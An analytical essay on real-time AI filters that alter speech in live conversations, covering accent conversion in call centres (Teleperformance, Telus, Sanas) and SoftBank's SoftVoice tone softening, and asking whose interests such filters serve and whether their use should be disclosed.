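# Whose agent is an AI that edits human conversations in real time?

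## What conversation filters change, and what it means to be someone's agent

A conversation filter is software that changes speech, video or text as it passes between people in a live conversation. Filters now in use convert accents, make angry voices sound calmer, reword chat messages and translate speech. According to SiliconANGLE's *Krisp launches listener-side, real-time accent conversion* (2026), the Californian company Krisp released a tool in 2025 that converts a user's own accent, and another in March 2026 that converts the accents a user hears.

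Suppose a customer rings a company about a wrong bill and shouts. The worker who answers speaks English with an accent he finds hard to follow. One program takes the harshness out of his voice before it reaches her headset. SoftVoice, from the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank, does this in call centres. Another program changes her pronunciation before it reaches him. Neither program changes the words, but the worker hears a calmer man and the customer hears a more familiar accent.

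SoftBank (2026) presents the softening as a "psychological shield" for the worker. That is plausible, but her employer buys the service, and employers have their own reasons to want calmer staff. The accent conversion could be meant to help the customer understand more, the worker repeat herself less, or the employer get through more calls. The audio could be identical in all three cases, so finding out whom the filter was meant to serve requires looking at who chose the settings and why.

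### How a live filter works, and what it costs in time

A live speech filter captures speech, analyzes it, transforms it and delivers the result. Krisp handles capture and delivery by installing a virtual microphone and a virtual speaker, which the calling software treats like ordinary hardware. Sound can then pass through the filter in either direction without changes to the phone system.

The two jobs in between are easiest to follow in a system with a published design. *PHONOS* (Quamer, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) describes a converter that shifts Indian-accented English towards General American. An encoder cuts the incoming sound into fifty slices a second and labels each slice with one of 200 codes, which roughly represent speech sounds but not the speaker's voice. A separate string of numbers, the speaker embedding, describes the voice. An accent translator then swaps the codes for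 those an American speaker would have produced, and a decoder builds new sound from the new codes and the speaker embedding. People can't usually record their own sentences in an accent they don't have, so the team made the training examples artificially. A text-to-speech program read each transcript in an American accent, and the team fitted that pronunciation to the original speaker's voice, rhythm and pauses.

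All this takes time, and the total is a simple sum:

delay = time to collect a chunk of sound + look-ahead + computing time

On a graphics processor, PHONOS collects sound in chunks of 80 milliseconds (ms). The encoder, the translator and the decoder each need another 40 ms of later sound, partly because people pronounce a sound differently depending on what comes next. This adds up to a delay of 200 ms before any computing, and the measured total is 241 ms. On an ordinary processor, the chunks are 160 ms long and the total delay is 370 ms.

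Cutting the look-ahead saves time but can ruin the result. *Streaming Non-Autoregressive Model for Accent Conversion and Pronunciation Improvement* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a converter with a delay of 0.8 seconds, most of it look-ahead. Ten listeners rated its output 3.78 out of 5 for sounding native, against 1.12 for the original recordings. A version with no look-ahead scored 1.23, so it had hardly converted anything. It also garbled the speech, raising a speech recogniser's word error rate from 18.3% on the original recordings to 33.5%.

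ITU's *One-way transmission time* (2003), a recommendation from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, states that most conversations feel immediate when the delay from mouth to ear is below 150 ms. It advises network planners not to exceed 400 ms. Krisp told SiliconANGLE that its listener-side converter adds less than 200 ms and that the human ear cannot perceive this. But the ITU's 150 ms includes network delay, so a filter that adds close to 200 ms exceeds it on its own.

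People don't usually recognise delay as delay, either. *Whose turn is it anyway?* (Seuren, Wherton and colleagues, 2021) compared recordings from both ends of 25 video consultations in British health services. In one, a nurse asks a heart patient about his medication. He answers almost at once, but because of a lag of about 750 ms each way, she hears silence. After 1.2 seconds she repeats the question, and his answer arrives while she is speaking. When an answer seemed to be missing, speakers blamed the technology in only three cases, and never blamed the lag. That lag came from the network and was longer than the fastest filters add, but a filter's delay comes on top of the network's. So even a filter that altered nothing could make a person sound hesitant or evasive.

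### What a filter can change, and where it can sit

Filters change words, tone, accent and language. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most radical example for words, a prototype text chat in which two people never write to each other directly. For example, Alice tells a chatbot standing in for Bob that she went to the cinema. The software extracts that fact, and another chatbot, standing in for Alice, mentions it to Bob when the moment seems right. One proposed design for political arguments would drop the outbursts and pass on only the core claims, in empathetic wording.

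Tone softening makes speech less angry or harsh and, in a voice filter like SoftVoice, does not change the words. Accent conversion changes the pronunciation but keeps the words and, as far as possible, the speaker's voice. Translation replaces all the words, and if a synthetic voice reads the result, the speaker's tone can also be lost.

The four are less separate in practice. When Quamer and colleagues ran Indian English speech through their system, PHONOS, without the accent step, the output scored 0.86 for similarity to the original voice, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With the accent step, the score fell to 0.72. A call centre would count that drop as a defect, but the researchers see it as a possible advantage because they built PHONOS for privacy, to let speakers hide where they come from. Much the same conversion can therefore serve the speaker in one setting and her employer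 in another.

A filter can sit in three places. A filter on the speaker's side changes what everyone hears of that person. A filter on the platform, the service that carries the call or chat, can change what everyone hears or reads without either person installing anything. A filter on the listener's side changes only what that person receives, and nobody else can tell. Krisp's listener-side tool for meetings works this way, and its user can switch it on or off at any time. Critics of accent software say that it pressures speakers to conform or erases their identity, and Krisp answers that the listener-side version leaves the speaker's voice untouched. This version does remove the pressure, but it also removes the most likely way for a speaker to find out that her colleague is hearing an edited version of her.

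Where a program runs is a poor guide to who controls it. Krisp's call-centre product converts both the worker's accent and the customer's on the worker's computer, but the contact centre is the client.

### Four parties, and who pays

Four parties have a stake. The speaker is the person whose words or voice the filter changes, and the listener receives the changed version. The two swap roles throughout a conversation. The deployer installs the filter and chooses its settings. The vendor builds and sells the filter, and makes many choices before a deployer is involved. For example, Krisp advertises that its customer-side conversion needs no accent selection or configuration, so its engineers have already decided which sounds need clarifying.

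The deployer is sometimes one of the two people talking, as when someone buys the meeting app for their own use, but on service calls it is usually a company. Asia News Network's *Japan's SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026) describes SoftVoice as a corporate service, and Krisp lists the benefits for contact centres as less repetition, shorter calls and higher satisfaction among workers and customers. Some of those benefits reach the people on the line, but neither the customer nor the worker pays for the service. To keep its client, the vendor has to please someone who is not in the conversation.

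### Agents, principals and conduits

An agent, in the sense that matters here, acts on behalf of another person and owes that person loyalty. The person is the principal. Someone selling a house may hire an estate agent, who should get the seller a good price. The buyer is a non-principal: the estate agent does not represent him, but still shouldn't lie to him about the roof. (Call centres also call their staff "agents", a usage best avoided here.)

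A loyal agent must do more than be useful. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) takes from agency law the rule that the benefits of an agent's actions go to the principal, and notes that work on aligning AI has not dealt with conflicts between a user's aims and the interests of the company that deploys the system. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) covers a related problem, in which an AI system negotiates or makes calls for someone and the other person may flatter it or press it for concessions. The principal in those cases is known, because somebody briefed the system before the call. When a filter edits what a shouting customer says to a worker, neither of them has briefed it.

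A filter might also be nobody's agent and act only as a conduit, a go-between that passes on what was said without adding, dropping or improving anything. Vendors rely on this idea when they promise that the content stays intact, but a filter that improves a voice is not strictly a conduit. We can still assess its fidelity, meaning how well it preserves what the speaker conveyed, including emotion, urgency and politeness as well as words.

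Aoyama and colleagues describe how Warren Weaver, an early theorist of communication, distinguished three ways a message can fail. Its symbols can arrive inaccurately, its meaning can arrive inaccurately, or it can fail to have the effect its sender intended. The softened complaint keeps every word, so its symbols arrive accurately. But it may well fail to have the intended effect if the customer was shouting so that somebody would treat his bill as urgent.

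Accent conversion can make words harder to recognise. In the PHONOS tests, a speech recogniser's error rate was 11% on the original Indian English recordings and 24% on the converted ones. Most of the harm came from the encoder and decoder, which were trained mainly on native English. Without the accent step, they raised the error rate from 11% to 35% for Indian English, but only from 5% to 7% for American English, so the loss fell mostly on the speakers the filter is meant for. The tests used only 400 utterances by four speakers, and people may understand the converted speech better than the recogniser did.

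### A definition that assumes the answer

Researchers call this field AI-mediated communication. The usual definition, from Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), is communication between people in which a computer system "operates on behalf of a communicator by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to reach some goal. This excludes technology that simply transmits messages, the ranking of news feeds, and assistants such as Siri, which represent no other individual.

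Hancock and colleagues define the system as a "computational agent", a term they base on a standard AI textbook, where an agent is anything that acts on its inputs to get the best expected outcome. Such an agent needs no principal. But the phrase "on behalf of a communicator" implies loyalty, and they compare the arrangement to that of principal and agent, with the human communicator as principal. The definition therefore assumes that the software is the agent of someone in the conversation. One of the dimensions they propose for sorting systems, role orientation, records on whose behalf the AI operates, and their examples are sender and receiver. These examples don't cover an employer who buys a filter for a call between two other people.

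The company can be considered the real communicator in the worker's half of the call, because she speaks for it. But the customer isn't speaking for the company that changes his voice, so this reasoning doesn't extend to his half.

*IMAGINE* (2022) raises a different objection, that the definition covers how messages are made but ignores how they are received. This is a little harsh, since Hancock and colleagues do foresee tools for receivers, such as lie detectors. But a filter at the listener's end goes further than a lie detector, because it replaces the message instead of commenting on it. Hancock and colleagues also mention Google Translate as a mediator that both sides use, but they don't discuss what it should do when the two sides want different things.

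*In the Middle, Not on Top* (2026) proposes AI that openly takes that middle position. It helps patients put their concerns into words and helps clinicians prepare replies, while leaving patients in control of what they share. This is an attractive model for care, where both sides mostly want the same thing, but it is harder to apply to a billing dispute, where their interests conflict.

### Three questions for every case

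Controlling a filter means installing it, choosing what it changes, and being able to refuse its changes. The ability to refuse varies a great deal. In an experiment reported in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026), an AI suggested messages to people arguing about politics, and many people used few or none of the suggestions. A live voice filter doesn't let the speaker review each sentence before it goes out.

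Disclosure means telling a person that a filter is running, what it changes and for whom it works. Hancock and colleagues noted that AI involvement commonly goes undisclosed, and asked whether it is enough to disclose the AI or whether people should also be told its goal. Fisher (2026), in *Krisp Launches Customer Accent Conversion for Global Contact Centers*, writes that nothing changes from the customer's perspective when Krisp converts the customer's accent. That is accurate about the sound the customer hears, but it also means he has no sign that the worker hears something different. Knowing about the AI also affects blame. Hancock and colleagues cite an early study in which people whose conversations went badly held their partners less responsible when an AI had suggested replies. A listener who doesn't know about a filter will presumably blame the speaker for its mistakes.

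Whether a filter leaves someone better or worse off depends on what would have happened to them with it off. It matters whom the designers had in mind. In an experiment by Huq and colleagues with 711 participants, suggestions built around the user's own stance left people about as sorted by opinion as before, while suggestions that also drew on other members' views made the groups more mixed. But a filter designed to help one person can still leave that person worse off in some ways. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three seniors and one junior, and let the junior send objections privately to an AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The juniors took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. Counting only messages would have made this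 look like a success, so the comparison needs to assess separately each thing that each person stood to gain or lose.

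## Accent conversion in call centres: Teleperformance and Telus

Teleperformance, a French company with more call centres than any other, announced in February 2025 that it was using software from Sanas, a Californian vendor, to soften its workers' accents during calls. A few months later Telus Digital, which runs call centres for the Canadian telephone company Telus and other firms, advertised a similar service using software from Tomato.ai. The companies clearly chose these filters, but it is hard to find out what customers knew about them and whether the workers were better off.

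People tend to choose a name for accent conversion that reflects their opinion of it. Sanas sells it as "accent translation", Teleperformance prefers "softening", and the Canadian unions call it "masking".

### How the software changes an accent

TELUS Digital's *How AI-powered speech enhancement is transforming global contact centers* describes a method similar to that of PHONOS, the research converter from the last section. The software encodes the worker's voice, changes only the features related to pronunciation, and decodes the result into sound in the same voice. Tomato.ai and Sanas do not disclose the details of their models.

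The middle step involves some guesswork. Many Indian speakers of English pronounce "vest" and "west" almost alike, and most Americans don't. To convert the word, the software has to work out from the surrounding speech which one the worker meant. If it guesses wrong, the customer clearly hears the wrong word. Sharath Keshava Narayana, the chief executive of Sanas, points out in Contact Center Pipeline's *Accommodating the Accents* that his software never turns speech into text, so no meaning can be lost in a transcript. That removes one source of error, but the software can still confuse words that the worker pronounces alike.

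Sanas's program runs on the worker's own laptop and usually takes 200 milliseconds, according to its co-founder Shawn Zhang in Canadian HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'*. Tomato.ai sends the worker's speech through a model in the cloud before it reaches the customer. The difference matters for privacy because workers often read names and account numbers back to customers.

The vendors say the software leaves words, grammar, pace and pitch unchanged. A worker who promises to "do the needful", a common phrase in Indian English, still says so, but in something close to an American accent. In *The AI startup erasing call center worker accents*, Chan (2022) reported on a demonstration by a man in Bangalore. With the software on, Chan couldn't tell his accent from those of friends in Brooklyn, but after a few more sentences noticed that "technology" had the stress on the wrong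 syllable. Sanas has had four years since then to fix such errors. But better pronunciation won't remove the mismatch between an American accent and Indian phrasing, and might make it more noticeable.

As Teleperformance and Telus Digital describe their use of the software, it also changes only the worker's speech, even though when two people struggle to understand each other, both have accents. Narayana said that his technology could "theoretically" help workers understand customers too, and Krisp already offers this.

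### Teleperformance's "win-win"

Thomas Mackenbrock, Teleperformance's deputy chief executive, told Bloomberg News that Indian workers were sometimes hard to understand, and that the software neutralised their accents with "zero latency", created more intimacy, made customers more satisfied and shortened calls. He called it "a win-win for both parties". Language Log's *A new voice morphing application* reproduces his remarks from a report in The Times.

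The latency isn't zero if Zhang's figure of 200 milliseconds is right. It's also unclear who the two parties are. Customers may enjoy the intimacy, and the company saves money when calls are shorter, but these remarks describe the worker only as hard to understand. In its own announcement, *Transforming customer experience with AI-powered speech technology* (2025), Teleperformance does promise workers more confidence, and it promises companies a way to reach customers around the world without costly changes to infrastructure. It gives no figures for these benefits. It says the software "builds trust at scale" but doesn't mention telling customers that the software is there.

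### Did Telus use it on its own customers?

Telus Digital put its description of the service online in June 2025, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Using AI to mask accents of call centre agents 'misleading,' says union*. The practice became a public issue on 30 April 2026, when Roch Leblanc, telecommunications director of the Canadian union Unifor, spoke to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. In the official transcript, *Evidence* (2026), Leblanc says that at least one of Canada's "big three" telephone companies, which he didn't name, was masking the accents of offshore workers, and that this changed who customers thought they were talking to. He testified that overseas workers had demonstrated the software to union members on calls between staff. He wanted a ban on any use of AI to deceive Canadians.

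Suspicion fell on Telus, partly because of the advertisement and partly because the other two companies, Rogers and Bell, told Global News they didn't use AI this way. MobileSyrup's *Telus Digital using AI to mask accents of offshore workers*, which summarises a Globe and Mail report, adds a story from Michael Phillips, head of the United Steelworkers local at Telus. He said an overseas worker had laughed while switching the masker on and off for a Telus employee, making a Filipino accent come and go.

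Both pieces of evidence concern calls between colleagues, and the press disagreed about whether customers had also heard the software. iPhone in Canada's *Telus Uses AI to Change Agent Accents. Rogers and Bell Won’t* (2026) read the Globe's report as saying that Telus was changing how offshore workers sounded to Canadian customers. MobileSyrup concluded from the same report that Telus Digital was using the software internally, and that it was unclear whether it had reached customers. Reevely (2026), in *Accent-smoothing AI tools conceal customer-service outsourcing, unions allege*, noted on 6 May that Telus sold the service but hadn't yet answered a question about its own use of it.

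Richard Gilhooley, a communications director at Telus, told Canadian HR Reporter that the company does not currently use the tool on calls with Telus subscribers in Canada. His statement does not cover earlier calls, or calls that Telus Digital answers for its many other client companies. Gilhooley also described customers spending less time on calls and workers reporting more positive conversations, which suggests that some customers have heard converted voices. But neither Leblanc nor Phillips described a call with a Telus customer, so the claim that Telus used accent conversion on its Canadian subscribers remains unproven.

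Gilhooley promised "clearer disclosure messaging" about AI in customer calls, including tools that improve "voice clarity and transmission quality". This implies that earlier messages were less clear, or that there weren't any. The new messages may not help much, because a customer who hears that a tool improves voice clarity will probably think of background noise, and won't learn that it changes the worker's accent or that the worker's employer chose it. Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination at Queen's University in Ontario, suggested a message like the familiar one about recording calls, telling customers that the conversation has gone through "voice processing". That would be better than saying nothing, but it also leaves out the change of accent and the employer's role.

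The argument has since moved towards jobs and AI in general. In the autumn of 2026, CUPE, a public-sector union allied with Leblanc's, told a federal council on labour and AI that workers needed transparency, consultation and strong legal protections. In November, about 3,000 Telus workers, some of them in call centres, approved a contract that runs to the end of 2031. According to *3,000 United Steelworkers members reach new contract with TELUS* (St. Pierre, 2026), the contract includes new limits on GPS tracking, better job protection when the company redeploys work, and commitments about possibly bringing work back to Canada. Accent conversion isn't among the terms St. Pierre lists, so the union seems not to have bargained over it.

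### The vendors' numbers

Almost all the evidence that accent conversion helps comes from companies that sell it or have bought it. Teleperformance and Telus Digital claim better understanding, shorter calls and happier customers, but give no figures. Zhang says that Sanas's clients report the same benefits, and that fewer customers hang up mid-call. He also says that workers' satisfaction rises in the surveys Sanas encourages its clients to run, but he gives no figures for any of these claims.

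It is also hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from changing the accent, because these products remove background noise as well. Telus Digital illustrates the benefits with an imaginary customer who calls about a delivery. The call centre is noisy, the line is bad and the worker has to keep repeating herself, but with the software the noise disappears and the call goes smoothly. The description of the call without the software doesn't mention an accent, so ordinary noise cancelling might have worked just as well. One reader of Language Log listened to a sample on Sanas's website and thought the main improvement was the silencing of other workers in the background. Zhou Koval says that on real calls, people often blame an accent for problems caused by a poor connection.

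In *What Agents Actually Think About Accent Translation Technology*, published on Sanas's website, Periatt (2026) writes that over 97% of workers keep the software on when they have the choice. Periatt doesn't say how many workers this covers, at which companies or over what period. If the figure is right, it suggests that few workers find the software intolerable, since they can turn it off. But people often leave software settings unchanged. Periatt also mentions that workers' pay often depends on customer satisfaction scores, so some may keep the filter on to protect their income. And workers never hear their own converted voices, so they know what they have agreed to only from how customers react.

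Periatt's other main figure is the staff turnover at Trajector, a company with an operation in the Philippines, which loses 0.8% of its workers a month against an "industry norm" of 5–10%. The same article puts average industry turnover at 52% a year, or about 4.3% a month, so the norm is too high by the article's own numbers. The gap is still large, but Trajector built its Philippine operation around rural hiring as well as Sanas, and workers in places with few other employers may stay longer whatever software they use. Periatt gives no turnover figure for Trajector before it adopted the filter.

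Independent evidence is scarce. In March 2025 Language Log looked for a credible outside evaluation of Sanas and found none, nor any explanation of the percentages on the company's website. It warned that speech researchers learned decades ago not to trust demonstrations. Academic teams have tested their own converters, including PHONOS, but those results don't show how well a commercial product works. The UCLA Initiative to Study Hate describes a project on Sanas that includes interviews with developers and workers. The researchers are hardly neutral, since they already call the technology "automated voice assimilation", but workers may speak more freely to them than in a survey run by their employer.

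### What the worker gains and loses

Zhang traces the idea for Sanas to a friend who worked in a call centre. Customers complained about the friend's accent, the complaints went into his performance reviews, and his ratings and pay fell. Workers in that position are already harmed when customers hear their real accents, so a filter that stopped the complaints would be worth having. His employer could also have stopped counting complaints about accents. That would have protected his pay without changing his voice, but it wouldn't have stopped the abuse or helped a customer who really couldn't understand him.

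The abuse is plausible. Several reader comments under iPhone in Canada's article insult Indians as a group, and call centre workers may hear such insults all day.

What the filter replaces also matters. The linguists Babel and Cardoso point out in *Accentism for profit?* that call centres have long trained workers to change their accents, and that some require them to take Western-sounding names. Periatt argues that this training is far more invasive than a filter that workers don't hear. That is a fair point where the filter ends the training, but it doesn't apply to a worker whose employer had previously left her accent alone.

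Workers' control over the filter varies. Periatt writes that workers have full control over switching it on or off, but Zhang, from the same company, acknowledges that some clients prefer to deploy it for all workers. Zhou Koval thinks that is a mistake and would let each worker decide, because some regard their accent as part of their heritage, while others are anxious about it and would feel more confident with the filter on. Even workers who control the switch can't select a different voice, according to Zhang.

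Her deeper objection is that the software spreads the idea that one accent is standard and the others need correcting. Babel and Cardoso compare the software to glasses that change the colour of people's skin. A worker could benefit from it on every call and still resent the idea it spreads, and call times and satisfaction scores wouldn't show that resentment.

### Would a company do this to an Australian?

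Maura Grossman, a research professor at the University of Waterloo, suggested to Global News asking whether companies would do this to an Australian or UK accent. If not, she said, it "sounds rather discriminatory". Akhilesh Agarwal, who spent two years in a Bangalore call centre, had made a similar point in the Times report, doubting that anyone would neutralise a Scottish or Irish accent. Babel and Cardoso ask the same about accents from Newfoundland and Quebec, and know of no public sign that companies use the software on workers from either place.

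A company could fail Grossman's test innocently, because most Canadians probably understand most Australians without trouble. A strong Scottish accent is a fairer comparison. One Language Log reader said he would gladly neutralise that accent, and another would neutralise most American accents, so at least some customers would apply the filter evenly. A company could pass the test by switching the filter on for workers whom customers often misunderstand, wherever they come from. Neither Teleperformance nor Telus Digital says it chooses workers this way.

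They would also need to measure misunderstanding directly. According to Babel and Cardoso, researchers have known for decades that the strength of an accent is a poor guide to how well listeners understand it. Many workers in India and the Philippines may have spoken a non-Canadian variety of English since childhood. A filter can therefore make a worker sound much less Indian without making her much easier to understand.

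Narayana replies that customers react more to the effort of understanding than to the accent itself. He accepts that accent conversion doesn't cure bias, and says its purpose is to let people speak naturally and still be understood. If he is right about the effort, the software deals with the actual cause of the trouble. But Sanas's own publicity also points to another possible cause. Periatt quotes a worker in the Philippines called Jay, who felt useless when customers kept asking for workers in the United States. A customer may ask for an American because he can't follow Jay, or because he doesn't want to deal with a Filipino. Zhou Koval thinks both happen. In the second case, the filter hides the accent that triggers the prejudice but leaves the prejudice unchanged.

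Research on related products gives the critics some support. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) surveyed 250 people and interviewed 26 speakers to study two commercial services that generate and clone voices. The quality of the voices differed across five regional accents of English, and they argue that such differences can reinforce the advantages of people with dominant accents. They didn't test accent conversion, but a converter with the same weakness would work worst for some of the workers whose accents attract the most complaints.

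An unconvincing accent filter may also expose workers to abuse. Babel and Cardoso report that call-centre workers have noticed customers becoming abusive when they decide an accent is fake, for instance because the words don't fit it. These workers seem to have been putting on accents themselves, so the observation may not fully apply to software. But one reader of iPhone in Canada boasts of provoking suspected scammers until "Kevin" gets angry and loses his Texas accent. Someone like that might well treat an honest worker the same way after hearing "do the needful" in a Texas accent.

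### What the customer hears, and what he concludes

Grossman also told Global News that it is very hard for customers when they want something done and can't understand the person on the line. Michel and colleagues cite several studies that found people take in information more easily in a familiar accent. Babel and Cardoso agree that familiarity helps, but conclude that listeners should hear more accents, since practice makes unfamiliar ones easier. That is probably right in the long run, but a customer whose phone has stopped working needs to understand one worker today, and a single call won't give him much practice.

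Critics complain that accent conversion deceives customers about where workers are. Leblanc told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that Canadians should have the right to talk to a human based in Canada, but customers can't use that right if they wrongly believe the worker is already there. Renee Sieber of McGill University called the practice "a kind of deception" in Global News. According to Language Log, such software is meant more to fool customers than to degrade workers, though it probably does both.

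Zhang compares accent conversion to noise cancelling, which nobody accuses of hiding a noisy room. Both can make speech clearer, but an accent also carries information about the speaker, which background chatter mostly doesn't. That information is unreliable, since plenty of people in Toronto have Indian accents and a customer who infers from one that the worker is overseas will often be wrong. Accent conversion makes this poor clue worse, which is less harmful than telling a customer outright that the call centre is in Canada.

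The vendors' measures can't distinguish better understanding from deception. Zhang counts fewer transfers to other workers as a benefit. But customers may stop asking Jay for an American because they now understand him, or because they think they are already talking to one. In both cases, the call gets shorter and the transfer doesn't happen.

Disclosure would help to separate accent conversion's two effects, making workers easier to understand and shielding them from prejudice. A worker could begin by saying that she is in Manila and that software is adjusting her pronunciation. The man in Chan's demonstration did something similar, saying that he was calling from Bangalore and that he was turning the software on, and this didn't make him any harder to understand. Customers who struggle with Filipino pronunciation would still get clearer speech. But the worker would lose some of her protection,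 because customers who dislike Filipinos would know where she is from and could be rude to her. The worker and the customer therefore have opposing interests in disclosure, and at present the employer decides between them when it chooses what to tell customers. Governments might not leave that decision to employers. Nathalie Blais of CUPE told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that American lawmakers and regulators were already looking at ways to bring call centres home.

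### Why the employer gains either way

The employer gets shorter calls if customers understand more, and fewer requests for someone local if they merely believe that the call centre is nearby. The software also lets the employer hire in more places. Telus Digital tells potential clients that the software lets them expand into "previously overlooked locations" and opens up more "cost-effective" ones. That can help people in those places, as it may have helped Trajector's rural workers, but it also gives the employer more people to choose from when it sets wages.

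The Canadian unions have their own interest in the issue because their members compete for work with the people whose accents the software changes. Leblanc told the committee that automation and offshoring had eliminated more than 20,000 telecom jobs in 10 to 15 years. He didn't attribute those losses to accent conversion, which is too new to have caused most of them, but the software could make customers more willing to accept further offshoring. The unions may still be right about customers, but they don't speak for the offshore workers.

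In June 2026, Sanas announced that it was opening its platform to developers and small businesses (Sanas, 2026). In August it recruited Jack Madrid, the head of the Philippine outsourcing industry's trade body, to lead its growth in the Philippines (Sanas, 2026). In October it introduced a product in which AI handles the conversation and a human supervises (Sanas, 2026). A worker supervising the AI would need an accent filter less, because the customer would mostly be talking to a machine.

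## Softening angry callers: SoftBank's SoftVoice

SoftVoice alters the customer's voice instead of the worker's. Customers usually call because something has gone wrong, and they can't turn the filter off.

### From a television programme to a product

Toshiyuki Nakatani, a SoftBank employee, had the idea after watching a television programme about customer harassment (*kasuhara* in Japanese). He thought yelling customers would be less frightening if they sounded like a comic character from a popular cartoon. The project came out of Innoventure, SoftBank's in-house programme for new businesses. According to SoftBank, a research institute it set up with the University of Tokyo and others also took part. The company announced the project in May 2024 under the name "Emotion Canceling" and launched the finished product on 2 February 2026.

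The software analyses pitch, intensity and other acoustic features of the caller's voice, and adjusts the aggressive ones to sound calmer. For example, it lowers the pitch of a piercing voice and raises that of a menacing bass. Asia News Network reports that SoftBank trained it on 60,000 hours of recorded voices, including shouting. SoraNews24's *Japanese telecom giant to make AI filter to soften angry customers voices* (2024) describes a demonstration in which a customer's bellow comes out as "Is this how you treat a customer of over five years? Hey…", with the barked last word softened to something like a sigh.

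The prototype could go further by letting workers choose from several male and female voices, according to *SoftBank AI will soften complaining customers' voices for BPOs* (2024). If the software replaced a caller's voice entirely, the worker could no longer hear the caller's anger, or whether he was old or frail. SoftBank's account of the finished product doesn't mention a choice of voices.

SoftVoice also suppresses background noise, records calls and plays automated warnings to callers who are abusive or stay on the line too long. AdverTimes's *「熊殺すな！」「AI使うな!!」* (2026), an article in a Japanese marketing magazine, reports that the warnings have three levels and that a manager has to approve them. These warnings may help workers more than the softening does. SoftBank says the heaviest burdens on workers are abusive language and callers who won't hang up, and changing a caller's tone doesn't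 address either problem.

SoftBank says the recordings help with compliance and quality control, but doesn't say whether they contain the original voice or the softened one. If a caller later complains that the worker ignored him, a reviewer who hears the original may think the worker was callous for staying so relaxed, while one who hears the softened version may wonder why he was upset.

### What the 30% measures

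AdverTimes reports that SoftBank tested the conversion with about 300 people, and that an index of how angry the voices seemed fell by more than 30% on average. SoftBank says the system did not measurably worsen call quality or increase the time workers took to handle calls.

Asia News Network describes the same figure as a 30% reduction in employees' "mental burdens", but a worker can notice that a voice sounds less angry and still find the call exhausting. SoftBank is more careful and says only that the results suggest the system can reduce stress.

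The 30% reduction is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale. If listeners rated anger from 0 to 10, a caller at 9 would fall to 6.3 and still sound plainly angry. That would fit SoftBank's intentions, since TechSpot reports that workers should still be able to tell when a caller is upset. The developers worried that a worker who missed the anger would respond badly and make the caller angrier. But an average of 30% could also mean that some callers sounded almost calm and others hardly changed.

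SoftBank doesn't explain in its announcement who the listeners were, whether they heard real customers or actors, or whether they had to solve anyone's problem. Shinnosuke Takamichi, the University of Tokyo speech researcher who worked with SoftBank, has published on related subjects. *Voice Conversion for Likability Control via Automated Rating of Speech Synthesis Corpora* (2025) is about making voices more likeable. *CALLS* (Saito, Iimori and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of Japanese speech modelled on customer-centre calls, including complaints, to help synthetic voices respond with empathy. Neither paper tests SoftVoice, so the only published results come from the company that sells it.

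Those results don't show what happened to the callers' problems. Handling time mostly measures the employer's costs. A worker who hears a calmer caller might close the complaint sooner without fixing anything, which would improve handling time. A better test would soften some calls and not others, then compare how many callers rang back about the same fault and how often workers passed a case to a supervisor. The calls where anger matters most, such as emergencies, are rare, so a small trial could easily include none.

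The results don't show that workers are better off either. SoftBank could have reported sick leave or resignations, which are closer to what a "psychological shield" should improve.

### The new duty on Japanese employers

Since 1 October 2026, an amended labour law has required every employer in Japan to take measures against customer harassment. According to AdverTimes, companies had tended to leave difficult customers to whichever worker was facing them, and the whole company is now expected to deal with them.

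Lu's *Japan telecoms giant creates AI filter that calms angry customer voices* cites a 2024 survey by the union UA Zensen, in which 46.8% of about 30,000 workers said they had faced anger or intimidation from customers in the previous two years. Outsource Accelerator reports that some customers demanded that workers kneel and bow in apology, and that more than 100 respondents had sought psychiatric help. A photo caption in Lu's article applies the survey to call-centre staff, but the union surveyed workers across service industries and other sectors, so the rate in call centres could be higher or lower.

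The worker has a strong claim to protection because, unlike the customer, she may be disciplined for hanging up. Her employer also requires her to take the call and profits from it. It seems right that the employer should have to reduce the harm to her, whether or not this makes customers happier.

Employers have their own reasons to use SoftVoice. SoftBank (2025) puts annual staff turnover at Japanese contact centres at about 30%, compared with 8.7% overall, and replacing people is expensive. The employer and the worker therefore want much the same thing from SoftVoice, which is less clearly true of accent conversion. Companies that buy the filter do not have to consider the caller's interests.

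Employers can also protect staff without changing anyone's voice. In April 2026 the railway company Odakyu gave station staff 90 body cameras to share across its 70 stations. Odakyu recorded no incidents in roughly the first month. It told AdverTimes that it didn't know whether the cameras were the reason, but many staff said they felt safer. A camera can discourage abuse because passengers see it, but callers can't hear SoftVoice working, so it gives them no reason to stop shouting.

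### Is tone part of the message?

SoftBank says SoftVoice doesn't change the meaning of speech and avoids "censoring the content of complaints". This is true if the content of a complaint is only its words.

Takamichi's own research suggests a wider definition. Suda, Takamichi and Fukayama (2025) divide the information in speech into three kinds: linguistic, which can be written down as symbols; paralinguistic, such as intonation and speaking style, which a speaker can control on purpose; and non-linguistic, such as the sound of a particular person's voice. If people can use intonation on purpose, a caller who raises his voice may be telling the worker something, and the filter removes part of it.

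Tone can turn harmless words into a threat or malicious sarcasm, as *Towards Probing Speech-Specific Risks in Large Multimodal Models* (2024) describes. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tests AI call-takers on scripted phone calls in which only the caller's delivery shows what the call-taker should do. In one, a 911 dispatcher returns a dropped call, and the distress in the caller's voice is the only reason not to treat the call as routine. In another, someone authorises a transfer in either a calm or a frightened voice. Few real calls depend so completely on tone, but a human dispatcher listening through a softening filter could miss the same distress.

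The best evidence on SoftBank's side is *Acoustic and linguistic representations for speech continuous emotion recognition* (2023), which analysed call-centre recordings. Callers' words were more useful than the sound of their voices for predicting frustration. Frustrated callers broke off, hesitated, corrected themselves and repeated things, and SoftVoice should leave most of this in place. A worker who listens closely could therefore still recognise a frustrated customer. But the study predicted frustration, not urgency, and used computer models, which don't get tired. After dozens of calls, a worker may rely more on tone to notice an unusual one.

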